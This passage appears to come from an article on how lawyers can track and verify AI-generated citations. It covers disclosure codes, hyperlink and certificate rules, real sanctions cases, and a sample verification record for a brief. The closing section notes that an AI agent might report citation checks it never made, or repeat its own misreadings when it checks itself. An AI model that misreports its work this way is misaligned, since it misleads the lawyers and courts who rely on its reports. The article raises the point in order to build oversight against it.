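Three optional codes cover why the author used AI, who directed the work, and whether anyone could reconstruct it. Co-counsel's outline might have arrived marked G2 and E0, which would have been a very useful warning. E0 would presumably have become E2 once the associate confirmed that the 18 cases existed. The outline would have had the same code if the associate had read only ten of the cases, so the partner would not have known which ones to open.

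The codes are also hard to apply consistently. Xexéo rates the article itself T2 for traceability in one section and T3 in another. The article also gets E3 because its author reviewed the structure and main claims, although E3 requires a person to review the entire text. The paper warns that extra codes can produce "false precision", and these examples suggest that the basic codes can too.

### Can somebody defend the claim?

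Mirończuk (2026) argues in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that responsible authors need "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of the work. On this view, even a perfect disclosure is not enough, because it can show exactly what a model did without showing that anyone has this ability.

The article distinguishes routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which someone uses a model's output as a basis for deciding what to claim or which sources should count. The same task can be either. Having a model collect possible references is routine if the researcher then assesses each one independently. Co-counsel let a chatbot choose both the arguments and the cases, which is cognitive delegation. Mirończuk allows this if someone properly evaluates the result, which nobody did in this case.

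This idea fits a delegation chain because each person needs warrant only for their own contribution. The associate could defend nine of the 30 citations, and nobody could defend the rest. But a person's understanding can't travel with a document, so a record can only name someone who claims to have it and whom the next person can question. Mirończuk suggests live questioning without AI as one way to test understanding, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the article's proposals work. A partner could try it by asking an associate to explain two of the cases over the phone.

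### Attached and linked sources

If a draft includes a copy of each case it cites, the receiver can check that the cases exist. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite in an "authentication folder". Another article in the National Law Review argues for a "Hyperlink Rule", under which each citation would link to a reputable database or an official site.

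According to eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026), which relays another writer's report, Illinois will be the first court system to formalize a rule requiring lawyers to hyperlink their citations. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a good idea. In Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, the ethics specialist Tyler Maulsby questions whether links would reduce fake citations or just give overworked lawyers more to do. Links can also save work, as in Ontario, where the courts' *Consolidated Provincial Practice Direction for Criminal Proceedings* doesn't require lawyers who link their authorities to file a separate book of them.

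Links and copies are very good at exposing invented cases, but they don't show that a case supports the argument. Since December 2024, Ontario has required every civil factum to include a signed certificate that its authorities are authentic. The Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to the Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 384/24)* (2024) explains that the rule presumes a decision is authentic if it appears in a recognized source such as CanLII, a free Canadian database. In the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), a lawyer cited real cases with correct CanLII references, so every link would have worked, but added quotations that weren't in them. The judge thought this might be "the next generation of AI hallucinations".

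*What Ontario’s authenticity certificate does not certify* (Shafabakhsh, 2026) describes a lawyer's six-month suspension that was based partly on a factum with four defective authorities. Three did not exist, but a check for existence might have passed the fourth.

Links are much more useful when the sender adds the page number and the words that support the claim. The receiver can then compare the source with the brief in a minute or two. In Kapahi, a search for the quoted words would have exposed the problem.

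### A record for the Friday brief

Here are six lines from an invented record for the brief as of Thursday night. Citations 1 to 18 are co-counsel's, 19 to 27 are the associate's, and 28 to 30 are the partner's. In practice, each line would also have a link.

| No. | Claim in the brief | Origin of the citation | Who read the case | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A party can waive a deadline by its conduct | Co-counsel's chatbot | Nobody | Associate confirmed only that it exists |
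| 11 | Accepting late payments waives the deadline | Co-counsel's chatbot | Nobody | Associate confirmed only that it exists |
| 22 | A waiver need not be in writing | Associate's database search | Associate, Wednesday | Page 6 supports this, but that contract did not require written waivers |
| 28 | A later demand does not revive the deadline | Partner's chatbot, Thursday 7:51 p.m. | Nobody | Not looked up |
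| 29 | Same as 28 | Partner's chatbot, Thursday 7:51 p.m. | Nobody | Not looked up |
| 30 | Same as 28 | Partner's chatbot, Thursday 7:51 p.m. | Nobody | Not looked up |

On Friday morning the associate looks up the partner's three cases and finds within minutes that number 29 does not exist. If the associate and the partner split the 20 cases still unread, they can read them in an hour and 40 minutes, at ten minutes per case. They discover that the court in number 11 found no waiver, because the seller had objected to every late payment. They remove both bad citations before the brief goes to local counsel.

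This works only if every new line is initially marked unread, no matter who adds it. Otherwise, readers could assume that the associate's earlier work covered the three citations the partner added after the record was complete.

A check should also lapse when someone changes the sentence it covers. If the partner edits claim 22 to say that a waiver never has to be in writing, the citation is still correct and the associate did read the case, but the case no longer supports the sentence. The partner would see the problem from the associate's note about the contract.

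### Which of the real failures it would have stopped

| Case | Would a record have helped? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lacey | Almost certainly | Copeland had no reason to claim he had read the cases, and Vahedy checked the ones he found himself |
| Johnson v. Dunn | Probably | Reeves's five false citations would have started as unread, though Cranford would still have had to raise this with a partner |
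| Deloitte | Probably | Nobody can open a book that does not exist, but the team would have had to update the record after the chatbots completed the footnotes |
| Mata | Only with a link to a legal database | Schwartz could have listed ChatGPT's excerpts as the source |
| Reddy v Saroya | Not if the contractor lied | He could have written "read" beside all seven invented cases, but could not have linked to them |
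| The two judges' orders | Only if staff could not issue an order without one | Both judges said an early draft had skipped the usual review |

Schwartz's case shows why the record has to include where someone read the source. ChatGPT had given him text that looked like court decisions, and reading it carefully would not have shown that the decisions were real.

A false assurance is the hardest problem. Anderson's law clerk told her that every citation had been double-checked, and a clerk willing to say that might also fill in a false record. Inventing a page number and a finding for every case is probably harder than saying "all checked", and a supervisor can probably test those details much more easily. But a busy supervisor could find 30 completed lines more convincing than one sentence, and check even less.

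The record wouldn't help with witness statements or most police reports. Those drafts should travel with the person's first account, as it was before AI or anyone else edited it.

### What colleagues, clients and courts each need

Colleagues need the full record because they can still correct the draft. Official guidance barely mentions this need. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells managers to set clear policies and train their staff, but it doesn't expressly require lawyers to tell co-counsel about AI use. It also warns junior lawyers not to use AI improperly on a supervisor's instructions. That warning wouldn't have helped Cranford, whose supervisor used ChatGPT himself and didn't disclose it.

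Other guidance mostly applies existing duties to AI, as the Alabama State Bar's 2026 opinion does, according to Workplace Privacy Report. The law firm FBT Gibbons reasons in *Click Copy Counsel* that the duty to supervise AI use extends to local counsel who may have had little part in the drafting. Firms that work together could settle the matter themselves by requiring a verification record in their co-counsel agreement. This would be a small addition to Goldin's arrangement with Anderson's firm, which already requires copies of the authorities 48 hours before filing.

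A new California law may push lawyers to tell each other when they have used AI on a draft. SB 574, signed on September 30, requires a lawyer who uses generative AI to disclose it to the court for all documents submitted there (chaptered text in GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). It is separate from SB 524, which covers police reports. Co-counsel who use AI to outline a brief but don't file it could comply most easily by telling whoever does. It isn't clear whether the legislature had this situation in mind.

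Clients need to know what affects their decisions. According to Legal AI Governance's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, lawyers don't have to mention AI in every matter, but they must if the client asks, the engagement terms require it, or the client's informed consent is necessary. Lawyers need informed consent before putting client information into AI tools that learn from what users type, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. California's guidance adds that lawyers must consider telling clients how they intend to use AI and what its risks and benefits are. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* suggests that firms consider covering this in their engagement terms.

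Most clients wouldn't want 30 lines about citations, but a client may be the last person to read a report before publication and should be able to ask for the record behind its references. A client's consent should also name the specific use of AI, so that agreeing to its use for analyzing code, as Deloitte's client did, doesn't also permit its use for footnotes.

Courts need accurate citations and a lawyer who answers for them, so links and a verification certificate are usually enough. SB 574 bars any citation that a lawyer responsible for the filing "has not personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. The full record should stay in the firm's files, because notes such as the one on number 22 reveal weaknesses in the argument. The firm can use that record to answer quickly if a judge later asks what happened.

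Insurers might eventually care about this disclosure too. Legal AI Governance reports that some insurers in California are starting to ask about AI governance when firms renew their policies, but there seems to be no published insurance guidance on what colleagues should tell each other about AI use in a draft.

### Will people fill it in properly?

Keeping the record adds little work, because somebody should be reading the cases anyway. At a minute a line, a 30-citation record adds half an hour to five hours of reading. On a tight deadline, the sender can list only what nobody has read, which would probably have been enough in Lacey. For a long consulting report, it makes sense to keep full lines only for claims that would cause real damage if wrong.

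The risk of box-ticking is a more serious objection. CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure*, a version of the GAIDeT generator, supplies the sentence "All were performed under full human supervision", which an author can include without considering whether it is true. A column for what the reader found is better because its contents should differ from case to case, but a chatbot can fill that in convincingly too.

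Lawyers also object that AI is now part of every tool. This is a problem for an AI label, because somebody has to decide which tools count. One DAISY participant realized only while filling in the form that translation tools and grammar checkers might. The objection matters much less for a verification record. When an associate finds a case through Westlaw's AI, the record can truthfully name the associate as its reader only if they read the opinion itself and not just the AI's summary.

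People will sometimes lie on these records, so receivers should test them. Nearly half the cases in Souster's list of authorities did not exist. If he had picked three at random and tried to open them, he would have missed the problem only about one time in eight. But three random picks from a record of 30 lines would miss a single false entry 90 percent of the time. So a signer should open the cases the argument depends on, and then a few others at random.

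### When an AI agent drafts and checks

An AI agent can now research a brief, write it, open the cited cases and report that it has verified them all. The associate might reasonably pass this on as "cite-checked". Even a traditional cite check may involve AI. Judge Wingate mentioned in a footnote that his chambers' cite-checking tool uses it, and that his law clerks verify the tool's work. The record therefore has to show whether a person or a machine opened each source. For number 11 in the Friday brief, it might read:

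| Check | Result | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Yes, found in a legal database | Agent, 2:14 a.m. |
| Does any quotation match? | The brief quotes nothing from it | Agent, 2:14 a.m. |
| Does it support the claim? | Yes | Agent, 2:15 a.m. |
| Has a person read it? | No | Nobody |

The first two results can be very reliable, since software can retrieve a decision and compare the words exactly. They should come from the tool's log of what it retrieved, because an agent might report a check it never made. The third result is a judgment, and in this example it is wrong.

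An agent that misread a case while drafting may misread it the same way while checking. Suppose ten citations in a draft don't support their claims. An independent checker that catches 80 percent of errors would miss two. If the drafting agent checks the citations itself, repeats its misreading in five of the ten, and catches 80 percent of the others, it would miss six. A second check by the same model may therefore catch far fewer errors than its test scores suggest. A different model would probably help, though it might share some of the same mistakes.

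The law is not entirely clear on whether a lawyer can rely on a machine's check of citations. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574* describes an earlier version of the bill under which lawyers would have had to personally read and verify every source they cited. The enacted text requires them only to have "personally verified" the citations. A lawyer could argue that reviewing the agent's report is enough, but relying on that argument would be risky. The State Bar of California advises that more autonomous systems need more oversight, and that no document should reach a court without a lawyer's review and approval.

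Mirończuk points out that as one system takes over more of the work, naming the stages where AI was used becomes less informative, and showing where human judgment remained matters more. If an agent had drafted and checked the whole Friday brief overnight, all 30 entries under "Who read the case" would have been "Nobody". Local counsel would have known before signing that no person had read any of the cases.
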